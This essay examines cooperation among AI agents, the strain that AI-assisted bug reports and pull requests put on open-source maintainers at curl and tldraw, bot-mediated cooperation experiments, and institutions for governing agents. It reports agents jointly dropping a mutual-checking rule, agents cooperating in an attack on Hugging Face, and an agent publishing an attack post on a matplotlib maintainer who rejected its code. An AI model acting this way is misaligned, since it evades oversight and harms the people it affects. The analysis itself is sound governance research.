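Most of these simulations treat cooperation among the agents as success, which makes sense only if everyone affected is part of the group. Suppose a village also depends on the GovSim lake, and the five agents take 10 tons of fish each. Anything the villagers caught would then shrink the stock, yet the agents would score perfectly on survival, equality and efficiency. Rehm's main measure has a similar gap because it counts a group that survives by expelling a member as a success.

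*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. The agents on the lake would harm the villagers without secrecy or intent.

Agents have also cooperated against others' interests outside these imagined cases. Xinrui Shi and colleagues found, and *PROVE* (2026) confirmed, that pairs of agents often jointly dropped a rule for checking each other's work. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents at OpenAI cooperated with one another. Making agents better at cooperating with one another would not have prevented either outcome and could have made both worse.

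## Open-source projects and automated contributions

The simulated lakes and towns had no people in them, but in open-source software, people and agents already draw on a shared resource every day, the time of the maintainers. Anyone may read, copy and change the source code, but a small group of maintainers, many of them volunteers, decides what goes into the official version. Outsiders report bugs and send pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Someone has to read each of these, which leaves less time for the others.

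### Cheap to send, expensive to check

An agent can write a detailed fault report in minutes. The maintainer, not the sender, then has to spend time working out whether the fault exists, whether an attacker could use it and how serious it is. Daniel Stenberg founded and leads curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. In his slides for the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he estimated that this work takes hours to days per report, and longer for the better ones.

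As an illustration, take a maintainer who has 10 hours a week for reports and needs one hour for each.

| Share of reports that are valid | Real faults found | Review time per real fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Two a week | 5 hours |
| 5% | One every two weeks | 20 hours |

In the bottom row, the maintainer spends 20 hours on the twenty reports it takes to find one real fault. If each report takes its sender five minutes, the senders spend an hour and 40 minutes altogether.

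Better reports don't solve the problem if there are also more of them. Suppose 20 reports arrive each week, 20 percent are valid, and the maintainer has time to read ten. The maintainer still finds two real faults a week, but the backlog grows by ten reports a week, which probably include two more real faults.

A careful, valid report gives the project something in return for the review. Somebody who passes on unchecked output is more like the agent that overfished the lake, because they may gain while everyone else waits longer. In one project's *Contributing* guide, the maintainers welcome AI tools but ask people not to send a change that took less effort to make than it would take to review.

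### curl stops paying for reports

From April 2019, curl offered a bug bounty, a reward for reporting vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. Stenberg ended the scheme on January 31, 2026. In earlier years, more than 15 percent of reports had identified real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5 percent did. Many reports described functions and crashes that a language model had made up.

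If a correct report earns $1,150, one with a 5 percent chance of being right is worth about $57 to its sender. That is poor pay for two days of research but good for a few minutes with a chatbot. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026), seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January. Some identified real bugs, but none of these was a vulnerability.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
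|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About one every 50 hours | Below 5% |
| April 2026 | About one a day | 15–16% |
| Several days in October 2026 | About ten a day | No figure |
| One batch from an automated scanner, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

Reports dropped off after the bounty ended, then came back in greater numbers without any payment. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports had stopped by April. The Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen reported in *Nödrop* that another 30 percent of reports identified ordinary bugs.

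Stenberg, quoted in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, mainly credits better AI tools for the improvement in curl's reports. Ending the bounty may also have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of another change: curl moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub and back within about a month. Bounties alone can't explain curl's earlier increase in reports, because HackerOne's figures showed no increase for Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, while curl's numbers rose sharply.

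### Good reports in unmanageable numbers

The April figures were good news for curl's users. At the earlier rate of one report every 50 hours, with fewer than 5 percent valid, curl would confirm fewer than nine vulnerabilities a year. At the April rate of one report a day, with 15 percent valid, it would confirm about 55. The maintainers also had to read only six or seven reports for each vulnerability, down from more than 20.

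Their total workload still doubled because the number of reports doubled. If each report took an hour to read, they would take about three and a half hours a week at the 2025 rate, seven at the April rate and 70 at October's rate of ten a day. Before the middle of the year, Stenberg, who already usually worked 50-hour weeks, was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

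Duplicate reports add to this. Many people run the same tools on the same code, so several may report the same flaw. Each correct report after the first makes work for maintainers without benefiting users.

The curl maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) writes that they returned to neglected features and documentation, and that the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long while. In the first week after the pause, curl received seven reports, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, according to his weekly letter of August 8, 2026. The surge in reports that the maintainers had feared didn't come until the autumn.

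Stenberg had also wondered whether the pause would bring in money, since curl kept supporting its paying customers throughout. No new companies signed up. He takes this to mean that commercial users were not worried, but the result would be the same if they were free-riding, each hoping that other companies would pay to keep curl secure.

The maintainers changed the rules again from October 26, asking people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and only serious ones in private. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the project "must act to survive". Over 90 percent of reports in the last few years had been below the serious level. However, attackers can now read about a minor flaw before users have a fix, so some of the burden of reviewing has shifted to curl's users.

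The curl project could not refuse minor reports outright, because the public catalogue of vulnerabilities has an appeals process. If curl declined to register a real vulnerability, someone else could do it.

### What the AI tools found

Ignoring AI-written reports would also leave real flaws unfixed. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months involved AI to some extent, and that they were typically accurate. curl's October 14 release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg brought it forward because one of them was rather significant. Given how common AI-assisted reports were by then, AI probably helped find that vulnerability. Some reports were useful even in the bad period. An article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026) mentions more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes.

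People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg on the social network Mastodon that they too were getting more and better reports. His poll was informal, and people with the same problem were probably more likely to answer.

Some developers welcome the tools. A developer of HAProxy, which spreads network traffic across servers, replied to Stenberg that they were clearing out bugs that had been in the code for ten years or more. Fixing these early should mean fewer rushed releases later and fewer arguments with reporters over what counts as a vulnerability. The developer also called the period exhausting.

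That argument depends on the backlog being finite. Stenberg is less sure that it is, because developers keep adding new flaws and curl's options can be combined in almost endless ways. AI tools try sequences that no real user is likely to run and report the odd results as vulnerabilities.

A batch of reports in November gives his worry some support. curl had signed up for a free service from the AI company Anthropic that scans open-source code, and it received an automated email that claimed to list 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned of. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but the maintainers judged nearly all of it minor, and Stenberg said he might reconsider taking part. The confirmation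 rate was low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

### tldraw closes to outside code

Code that works can also waste a reviewer's time. In January 2026, the maintainers of tldraw, a drawing tool with public source code, announced that they would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. The requests had looked good and passed the automated tests, and the team had begun to accept some. Ruiz (2026) writes in *Stay away from my trash!* that he then noticed the contributors had ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes halfway, and sent dozens of requests to dozens of other projects.

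Steve Ruiz traced some of the strangest contributions to his own AI tool. He had been typing a few words about a problem, and the tool expanded them into what looked like a well-researched bug report. Sometimes the bug did not exist, but outsiders gave the report to their own AI tools, which produced a fix anyway. In the past, a vague note would have put people off, because they would have had to do the thinking themselves.

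Ruiz and his team use AI-written code every day. He argues that outside code was worth reviewing when it was hard to write. If he can get the same code from his own tools in minutes, and knows the project better than the sender does, reading the sender's version may take more time than it saves. tldraw's *Contributing* page still invites bug reports and suggestions.

He does not say how many pull requests tldraw received or what share of them were good. His only figure is for Excalidraw, another drawing tool, which received more than twice as many pull requests in the fourth quarter of 2025 as in the third. The case therefore explains why a maintainer might stop accepting outside contributions, but it is poor evidence of how large the problem was.

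### An agent attacks a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and linked to it from the closed request (Willison, 2026).

matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that the task was also meant for beginners. He had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to write the code, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from doing it. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth making at all.)

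The person running the agent came forward anonymously later that month. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he said that the agent's main job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. He called it a social experiment. According to The Decoder, he also claimed that he had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. Nobody can check this anonymous account, but he did leave the agent running for six more days.

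Shambaugh suffered for enforcing a rule that protects every maintainer of the project, whoever decided to attack him. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Players in the public goods game gave up a few tokens to punish a free-rider, but Shambaugh's losses included damage to his reputation. Other maintainers may now hesitate to turn an agent away.

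### Mostly people, not agents

Of these cases, only matplotlib's clearly involved an autonomous agent. The reports to curl came mostly from people who used AI tools, and some of them submitted the output without adding a word. Anthropic's scanner did send its findings by automated email, but at curl's request. Ruiz describes tldraw contributors who used AI coding tools. The short gaps between their changes and the number of projects they targeted suggest that some had automated most of the work, but he could not tell how much they had automated.

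A rule against autonomous agents would therefore have prevented very little of the extra work at curl or tldraw. Such a rule might matter more in future, because an agent's operator doesn't have to spend even five minutes on each report.

### Lost attention and income

AI tools can also reduce what maintainers get back for their time. Godot's maintainers (2026), who develop an open-source game engine, find reviewing tedious but rewarding, because the person they correct may one day become a maintainer and review other people's code. If the advice goes to a machine instead, they lose that hope, and the time spent reviewing becomes harder to justify. This reciprocity between generations of contributors can break down even if every pull request is correct.

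In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of how open-source projects lose their users' attention. In vibe coding, an AI agent builds the software and chooses which open-source components to use. This makes software cheaper to produce, but the user may never read a component's documentation, report a bug or deal with its maintainers. Many maintainers earn their living through such contact.

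A project could become more popular and still fail. For example, suppose its upkeep costs $10,000 a year and it earns $2 from each person who uses it directly.

| | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total users | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Direct users | 6,000 | 3,600 |
| Income | $12,000 | $7,200 |

In Koren and colleagues' model, when projects earn money only from direct users, wider use of vibe coding leads to fewer and worse open-source projects, and people end up worse off overall even though software becomes cheaper to make. They conclude that open source can't continue at its present scale unless maintainers earn money in some other way.

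The result depends on that assumption about income and comes from a model, not from records of what projects earned. curl sells support contracts and takes sponsorship, so it doesn't need website visitors in the same way. Stenberg's weekly letter of June 12, 2026, mentions CodeRabbit AI as one of its newer sponsors. curl's problem was too much attention that brought in no money, which the model doesn't describe.

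### Whom each response shuts out

Projects have tried several ways to protect their reviewers, and maintainers have discussed others.

| Response | Who loses access | Who can still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Close to outside code (tldraw) | All outsiders, with or without AI | Anyone with a fault report or an idea |
| Accept only known contributors (Joplin) | Newcomers | Regulars, including those who use AI |
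| Require a human in the loop (matplotlib) | Agents that identify themselves | People who pass on AI output |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Honest users of AI, if disclosure counts against them | Anyone who doesn't admit it |
| Ask for a deposit | People who can't afford to lose it | Companies and well-paid researchers |
| Limit open pull requests per person (curl) | Nobody, but prolific contributors must wait | Everyone |

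The first two are the easiest to enforce, because a maintainer doesn't have to guess how somebody wrote their code. They also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* announces that the project will close newcomers' requests without reading them. Seamly, another open-source project, restricted pull requests to its own team, and a contributor who had sent two pull requests days earlier could no longer open new ones. In the forum thread *Gatekeeping by limiting pull request submission*, he wrote that it was hard not to find the community unwelcoming, and the project lifted the restriction.

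Vouching would soften this by letting in anyone whom a trusted member recommends, but it takes some of the members' time and excludes capable strangers who know no members. Documenso's *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the team approaches a few trusted contributors. Documenso said it was responding to attacks that smuggle harmful code into widely used software, so this closure is not evidence of overworked reviewers.

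Disclosing AI use has become nearly useless at curl, because it can't help maintainers tell good reports from bad ones when every report involves AI. It probably would not have helped at tldraw either, since the troublesome contributors ignored the template they were supposed to fill in.

A deposit that senders lose if their report is wrong would narrow the gap between the effort of sending a report and the effort of checking it. Under curl's old bounty, a sender who was right 5 percent of the time would lose money on average if the deposit was more than about $60. With a $60 deposit, a researcher who was right half the time would still expect to earn about $545 per report, but without a bounty would lose $30 on average. Projects would also have to decide whether to refund somebody who reports an ordinary bug as a vulnerability. Stenberg rejected the related idea of an entry fee because of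 the work of handling international payments and refunds, and because it would keep out some people with real findings.

curl tried public shaming as well. Stenberg promised to ban and ridicule people who sent junk, and one of them told him that it had ruined their professional life. He thought that such people were often just misled and could learn from the experience. Shame can only work on people with a name to lose, which the anonymous operator of an agent doesn't have.

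Curl's limit on pull requests is milder. In October 2026 the project was getting many more pull requests written with AI, some from people who didn't seem to understand what they had sent. Stenberg announced in his weekly letter of October 24 that nobody could have more than two open at once. Newcomers can still contribute, but it is pointless to send twenty at a time. Someone could get around the limit by opening several accounts.

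### Collapse or adaptation?

Members still follow and enforce the rules at curl, tldraw and matplotlib, so none of these institutions has collapsed, and the evidence so far suggests that they are adapting. curl's maintainers rewrote their rules repeatedly within a year, kept assessing reports and fixed 22 vulnerabilities in one release. After the July pause, they soon returned the queue of other work to its normal length. matplotlib's maintainers enforced their rule against an agent, which then attacked one of them for doing so. tldraw stopped accepting outside code, but it did so openly and replaced the old rule with one it can enforce.

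More projects are withdrawing the open invitation to send code, which is itself an institution. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) reports that the browser engine Ladybird stopped taking public pull requests on June 5. This adaptation has drawbacks, and newcomers bear many of them. If beginners can't send code, fewer of them will become maintainers, and in a few years projects will have fewer people to share the reviewing. None of these projects has been closed to outside code for long enough to show whether that happens.

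We are also more likely to hear about projects whose maintainers write about them. curl's founder works on it full time and writes about it almost every week. A volunteer who gives up on a small project may just stop answering, and then nobody announces a new policy or publishes a validity rate. To find out how often this happens, researchers could follow a large random sample of projects and record how long reports wait for an answer, how many changes go in without review, and how many newcomers are still contributing a year later.

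## Bots and institutions designed to sustain cooperation

The open-source projects protected their maintainers by limiting whom they had to deal with. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, similarly let group members choose whom to deal with. They also added bots that played alongside the people and suggested whom to leave or join. They recruited 1,024 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and put them in 64 groups of 16.

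Each person started with links to about four neighbours and played a public goods game with them for 30 rounds. A person could either cooperate with all their neighbours, paying five cents per neighbour to give each one ten cents, or defect and pay nothing. After each round, the software picked 5 percent of all pairs at random. One member of each pair could see whether the other had just cooperated, and could then break their link, or form one if they had none.

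### Suggesting whom to leave

Most groups with bots had 16, each linked to a different person. Some bots played tit-for-tat, and the rest always cooperated. In three kinds of group, each bot also offered its neighbour extra chances to change a link with another person, and the neighbour could decline.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
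| A chance to make or break a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A chance to link to someone who had just cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to leave someone who had just defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Each row covers eight groups. In groups whose bots only cooperated or played tit-for-tat, cooperation declined much as it did without bots.

Much of the benefit came from having more chances to change partners. In groups where bots made random suggestions, cooperation ended 32 points higher than in groups without bots. Suggesting that people leave defectors added another 11 points, even though those groups happened to start with less cooperation.

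In Shirado and Christakis's regression, cooperation fell about as fast in groups where bots introduced people to cooperators as in groups without bots. The introductions therefore seem to have had no effect, rather than reducing cooperation as Shirado and Christakis say.

### Why a good example was not enough

The payoffs help explain why leaving defectors works. Take a person with two neighbours who cooperate and up to three who defect.

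| Defecting neighbours | Earned by cooperating | Earned by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5 cents | 20 cents |
| 2 | 0 cents | 20 cents |
| 1 | 5 cents | 20 cents |
| 0 | 10 cents | 20 cents |

A cooperator saves five cents a round by leaving a defector. Defecting still pays more in any single round, but each cooperator who leaves costs the defector ten cents a round for as long as the link stays broken.

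A bot that always cooperates gives its neighbour ten cents whatever the neighbour does, so it adds no reason to cooperate. A tit-for-tat bot rewards cooperation, but by less than cooperating costs. Someone with four human neighbours and one such bot pays 25 cents to cooperate and gets ten back from the bot in the next round.

The model by Fu and colleagues is consistent with this failure. With these payoffs and about 5.4 neighbours per person, it predicts that cooperation gains an advantage over defection only once tit-for-tat agents hold 39 percent of the places in the network. In the experiment, bots made up about 18 percent of each person's neighbours.

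People also cooperated less when they had more neighbours, but more when more of those neighbours cooperated. Losing a defector therefore made a person more likely to cooperate. Gaining a cooperator had little effect, because the effect of having another neighbour nearly cancelled out the effect of that neighbour's cooperation. When a bot introduced a defector to a cooperator, the defector's behaviour hardly changed and the cooperator gained a defecting neighbour.

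A bot that set a good example also had little effect in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, where three people shared a group with one bot for ten rounds. People gave similar amounts whether the bot gave all of its 100 tokens, nothing or the group's average. This is surprising, because a bot that gives 100 tokens instead of none raises the average contribution of each person's three groupmates by 33 tokens. If people had responded like the Zurich students, they would have given about 14 tokens more in the next round. But participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell that one member was giving everything. The experiment also had only about 26 groups for each type of bot, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

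### One bot, in plain sight

Shirado and Christakis also ran eight groups in which people knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from the bots, and cooperation still rose. The machine penalty may matter less here because the bots mainly affected how people treated one another.

In another eight groups, a single bot with five links raised cooperation well above the level without bots. It cut its links to neighbours who defected and linked to cooperators. If a cooperating neighbour was linked to a defector, the bot suggested leaving the defector. If a cooperating neighbour had no links to defectors, it suggested a link to another cooperator. By the later rounds, it was making these introductions more than half the time. Unlike the introductions that failed in the larger experiment, these were only for cooperators who had no defectors around them.

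### Did the bots isolate anyone?

Shirado and Christakis describe cutting links with defectors as a decentralised form of ostracism. In the groups with 16 bots, everyone kept a link to a bot throughout, so nobody was alone, but a defector could lose every human neighbour. Shirado and Christakis do not report how many did. The number of links between people fell at first and then recovered, and by the last round it did not differ significantly from the number in groups without bots. It is therefore unlikely that many people had no human neighbours at the end, although a few may have.

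In the groups with one bot, a person could lose all their neighbours and would then have no choice to make that round. This could distort the results because, if ten of 16 people cooperate and three of the defectors drop out of the count, the cooperation rate rises from 63 to 77 percent without anyone changing their behaviour.

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) found a gentler approach in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*. Groups of 16 people played the same game for 15 rounds, without bots as players. A program with access to the whole network suggested which links to make or break, and people could refuse. The researchers trained one version of the program by trial and error on simulated players. Across the four conditions, cooperation started at an average of 69.5 percent.

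| Program's suggestions | Groups | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random changes | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separate defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned by trial and error | 13 | 77.7% |

The third program followed a rule based on the 2020 bots, but cooperation fell. The game was half as long and had no cooperative bots, so this was not an exact replication. Still, the result suggests that the rise to 79.4 percent depended partly on the details of the earlier experiment.

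The trained program nearly always suggested forming links between cooperators and breaking links between defectors. Early in the game it also suggested many links between defectors and cooperators, but later it increasingly advised cooperators to break their links with defectors. Defectors usually ended up with few neighbours, almost all of them cooperative. A much simpler program that imitated this pattern worked about as well in 14 more groups, so the approach does not require sophisticated AI.

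Under the trained program, defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so the approach did not work by making defection unprofitable. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform also made people cooperate.

### Language models on networks

Researchers have since had language models play in similar networks. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), four freely available models played a public goods game on several kinds of network. They cooperated more on random networks, and much more when the prompt emphasised benefits to society. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) reports that people tend to cooperate more when they have fixed neighbours, whereas the models of that time cooperated more when anyone could meet anyone.

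*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares nine language models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma on the same networks. The model the researchers selected reproduced the early fall in average cooperation and its later levelling off, but it matched people's behaviour less consistently in finer detail. Even if a partner-suggesting program works on simulated players, it therefore still needs a test with people, like the one McKee and colleagues ran. In these three studies, the language models were players and did not suggest partners to people.

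### Why well-behaved agents may still need institutions

Changing partners helps only if people can stop sharing with a defector. Fishers on the same lake can't do that, so they need rules for using the lake.

In a 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues apply this idea to agents that share open-source code, public databases or computing power. They argue that agents can cause harm together even if each is aligned, meaning it behaves as its user or developer intends.

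In the four-player public goods game, if each owner wants as many tokens as possible, agents loyal to their owners will contribute nothing, which leaves every owner worse off than if all had contributed. An agent aligned with everyone's interests would contribute, but its owner could then gain by switching to a more selfish agent. Even agents aligned with everyone's interests can overfish a lake if they have no information about how much the others are taking.

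The position paper calls for research on what makes sanctions understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and on how groups recover after cooperation fails. It does not call for more punishment, and it has no experimental results yet.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* offers some indirect support. It takes an existing classification of failures, based on 1,642 records of agents at work, and finds that nearly all the failures match problems every organisation has to solve. But the categories may be broad enough to fit almost anything, and a familiar problem may still need a new solution.

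### Ostrom's principles when owners can copy their agents

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom identified eight features of communities that had managed shared resources for a long time. These communities had clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, a say for the people affected, monitoring, graduated sanctions and accessible ways to settle disputes. Outside authorities also let them organise themselves, and large systems had several levels of organisation.

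Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that human institutions often depend on lasting identities and reputations, but an agent's owner can copy, replace or reconfigure it. This especially affects four of Ostrom's principles.

**Boundaries.** Suppose five owners each have one agent on a lake that can supply 50 tons a month, and the rules give every agent an equal share. If one owner adds five copies of their agent, each of the ten agents gets five tons, so that owner receives 30 tons and the other four receive five each. The boundary still works if the rules count owners as the members and give each owner one share, however many agents they run.

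**Monitoring.** Software can record everything an agent does, which is often easier than watching a fisher, but the records are hard to check. If three independent monitors each miss 20 percent of offences, all three will miss the same offence less than 1 percent of the time. Three copies of one model may all miss the same offences, so together they could still miss 20 percent. Törnberg recommends reviewers with different owners and, where possible, different underlying models. He also warns that public records can help agents coordinate in ways nobody authorised.

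Graduated sanctions start with a mild penalty, to allow for honest mistakes, and get harsher with each repeat offence. Suppose an offence gains an agent's owner $30, and the fines are $10 for the first offence and $50 for the second. An owner with a fixed identity gains $20 from the first offence but would lose $20 on the second. An owner who can rename the agent each time gains $20 from every offence, because each one counts as a first offence. Preventing this would require a first fine of more than $30, which would remove the leniency towards honest mistakes. Graduated sanctions therefore work for agents only if penalties are based on the owner's record, even when the agent's name changes.

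**A say in the rules.** If every agent has a vote, whoever can afford to run the most copies wins the vote. Ostrom distinguished between everyday rules, the rules for changing them, and decisions about who holds authority. Törnberg would have people set the group's goals and acceptable risks, and let agents decide how to pursue those goals. People who depend on the resource also need a say, even if they own no agents.

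### Tools that reach the owner

Each of these adaptations requires some way to hold owners responsible. Four tools could help, each with its own drawbacks.

| Tool | Problem it addresses | Cost in privacy or openness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity tied to an owner | Offenders return under new names | Ends fully anonymous participation |
| Usage limits | A few owners take most of the resource or the reviewers' time | Holds back careful people who contribute a lot |
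| Deposits | Sending work costs less than checking it | Excludes people who can't spare the money |
| Sanctions on owners | Owners keep the gains from an agent's misconduct | Requires records that may contain users' private data |

Maintainers cannot hold an anonymous operator responsible, as the matplotlib case showed. Srinivasan (2026), writing on legal liability, argues that even perfect records are not enough without standards that connect agents to their developers. An independent body could protect privacy by keeping the owners' names and revealing one only after confirming an offence, but this would still discourage people who don't trust the body to keep their names secret.

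Limits are simpler, but there is little evidence that they work. In Rehm's simulations, laws that could set catch limits hardly helped when fish were scarce, and curl's limit on open pull requests is too recent to judge. Limits also require linking accounts to their owners, because otherwise an owner can get around them by opening more accounts.

Deposits can work even when nobody knows who owns an agent. In the example above, an owner who forfeits a deposit of more than $30 at the first offence gains nothing by renaming the agent. Each copy also needs its own deposit, so an owner with a thousand agents has to set aside more than $30,000. The main evidence on deposits is practical experience, such as Stenberg's decision against an entry fee for curl.

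Törnberg proposes that agents' owners contribute work instead of money. In his scheme for scientific publishing, owners earn credits when their agents review papers and spend them when their agents submit papers. If each paper needs three reviews, an owner who submits 100 papers has to supply 300 reviews. He acknowledges that agents might write superficial reviews or collude to approve each other's work, so someone must review the reviews. He designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that uses this system, but reports no results from it.

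Sanctions on owners work only if someone can trace the offence to them. If an offence earns an owner $30 and the fine is $100, an owner with a 20 percent chance of being caught still expects to profit. At 50 percent, the expected fine is $50 and the offence is no longer profitable. The die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues support holding owners responsible even for vague instructions, but they did not test whether the threat of a penalty keeps people honest.

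Responsibility is harder to assign when several developers' agents cause harm together. Srinivasan discusses three rules that lawmakers could adopt. Suppose three developers are equally at fault for a $90,000 loss and one is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full amount from the other two. Under the second rule, each developer pays only for its own share of the fault, so the victim recovers $60,000. Under the third, the developer of the agent directing the others is presumed to be mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. Joint and several liability protects victims best, but it may discourage small developers from letting their agents work with other developers' agents.

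Another approach is to build enforcement into the software. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies this to agents in a simulated market where firms might collude. A public document sets out which conduct is allowed, what the penalties are and how an offender can regain good standing. A separate program applies these rules and records each decision. This makes enforcement more predictable, but the penalties are simulated, so no real owner bears them.

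### Who controls the institution?

Whoever registers the owners, sets the limits and judges offences gains power over everyone else. Newcomers may be unable to afford the deposits and lawyers that large companies can easily pay for. If the organisation in charge also runs its own agents, it could enforce the rules more strictly against its competitors. Törnberg warns that even choosing judges by their past performance can concentrate power among those already established. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that some of the institutions people have used to enforce cooperation were coercive regimes.

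One safeguard is to record decisions, publish the reasons and allow independent appeals. Törnberg favours this, although he concedes that appeals can repeat the original bias if they are not truly independent. McKee and colleagues suggest letting people opt out of dealing with the system. Opting out would work in a game, but it offers little protection to a programmer if every major project relies on the same register.

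Bots might also sustain cooperation without a central authority. Those in the 2020 experiment acted only on local information and could not force anyone to do anything, but the same researchers wrote the rules for all of them. Han and colleagues point out that agents owned by one company may act together, so a network of many small agents can still have a single owner.

Concentration can also occur without an institution. If nobody limits catches on the lake, the owner with the most agents can take the most fish. This is a good reason to have rules, but not to let the largest company write them. A better arrangement would separate the people who keep the register from those who run agents, and give everyone who depends on the resource a vote on both. Törnberg proposes comparing different rules on matched groups of agents. Such experiments could show which rules agents follow but, as he acknowledges,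 not whether the goals behind the rules are legitimate.
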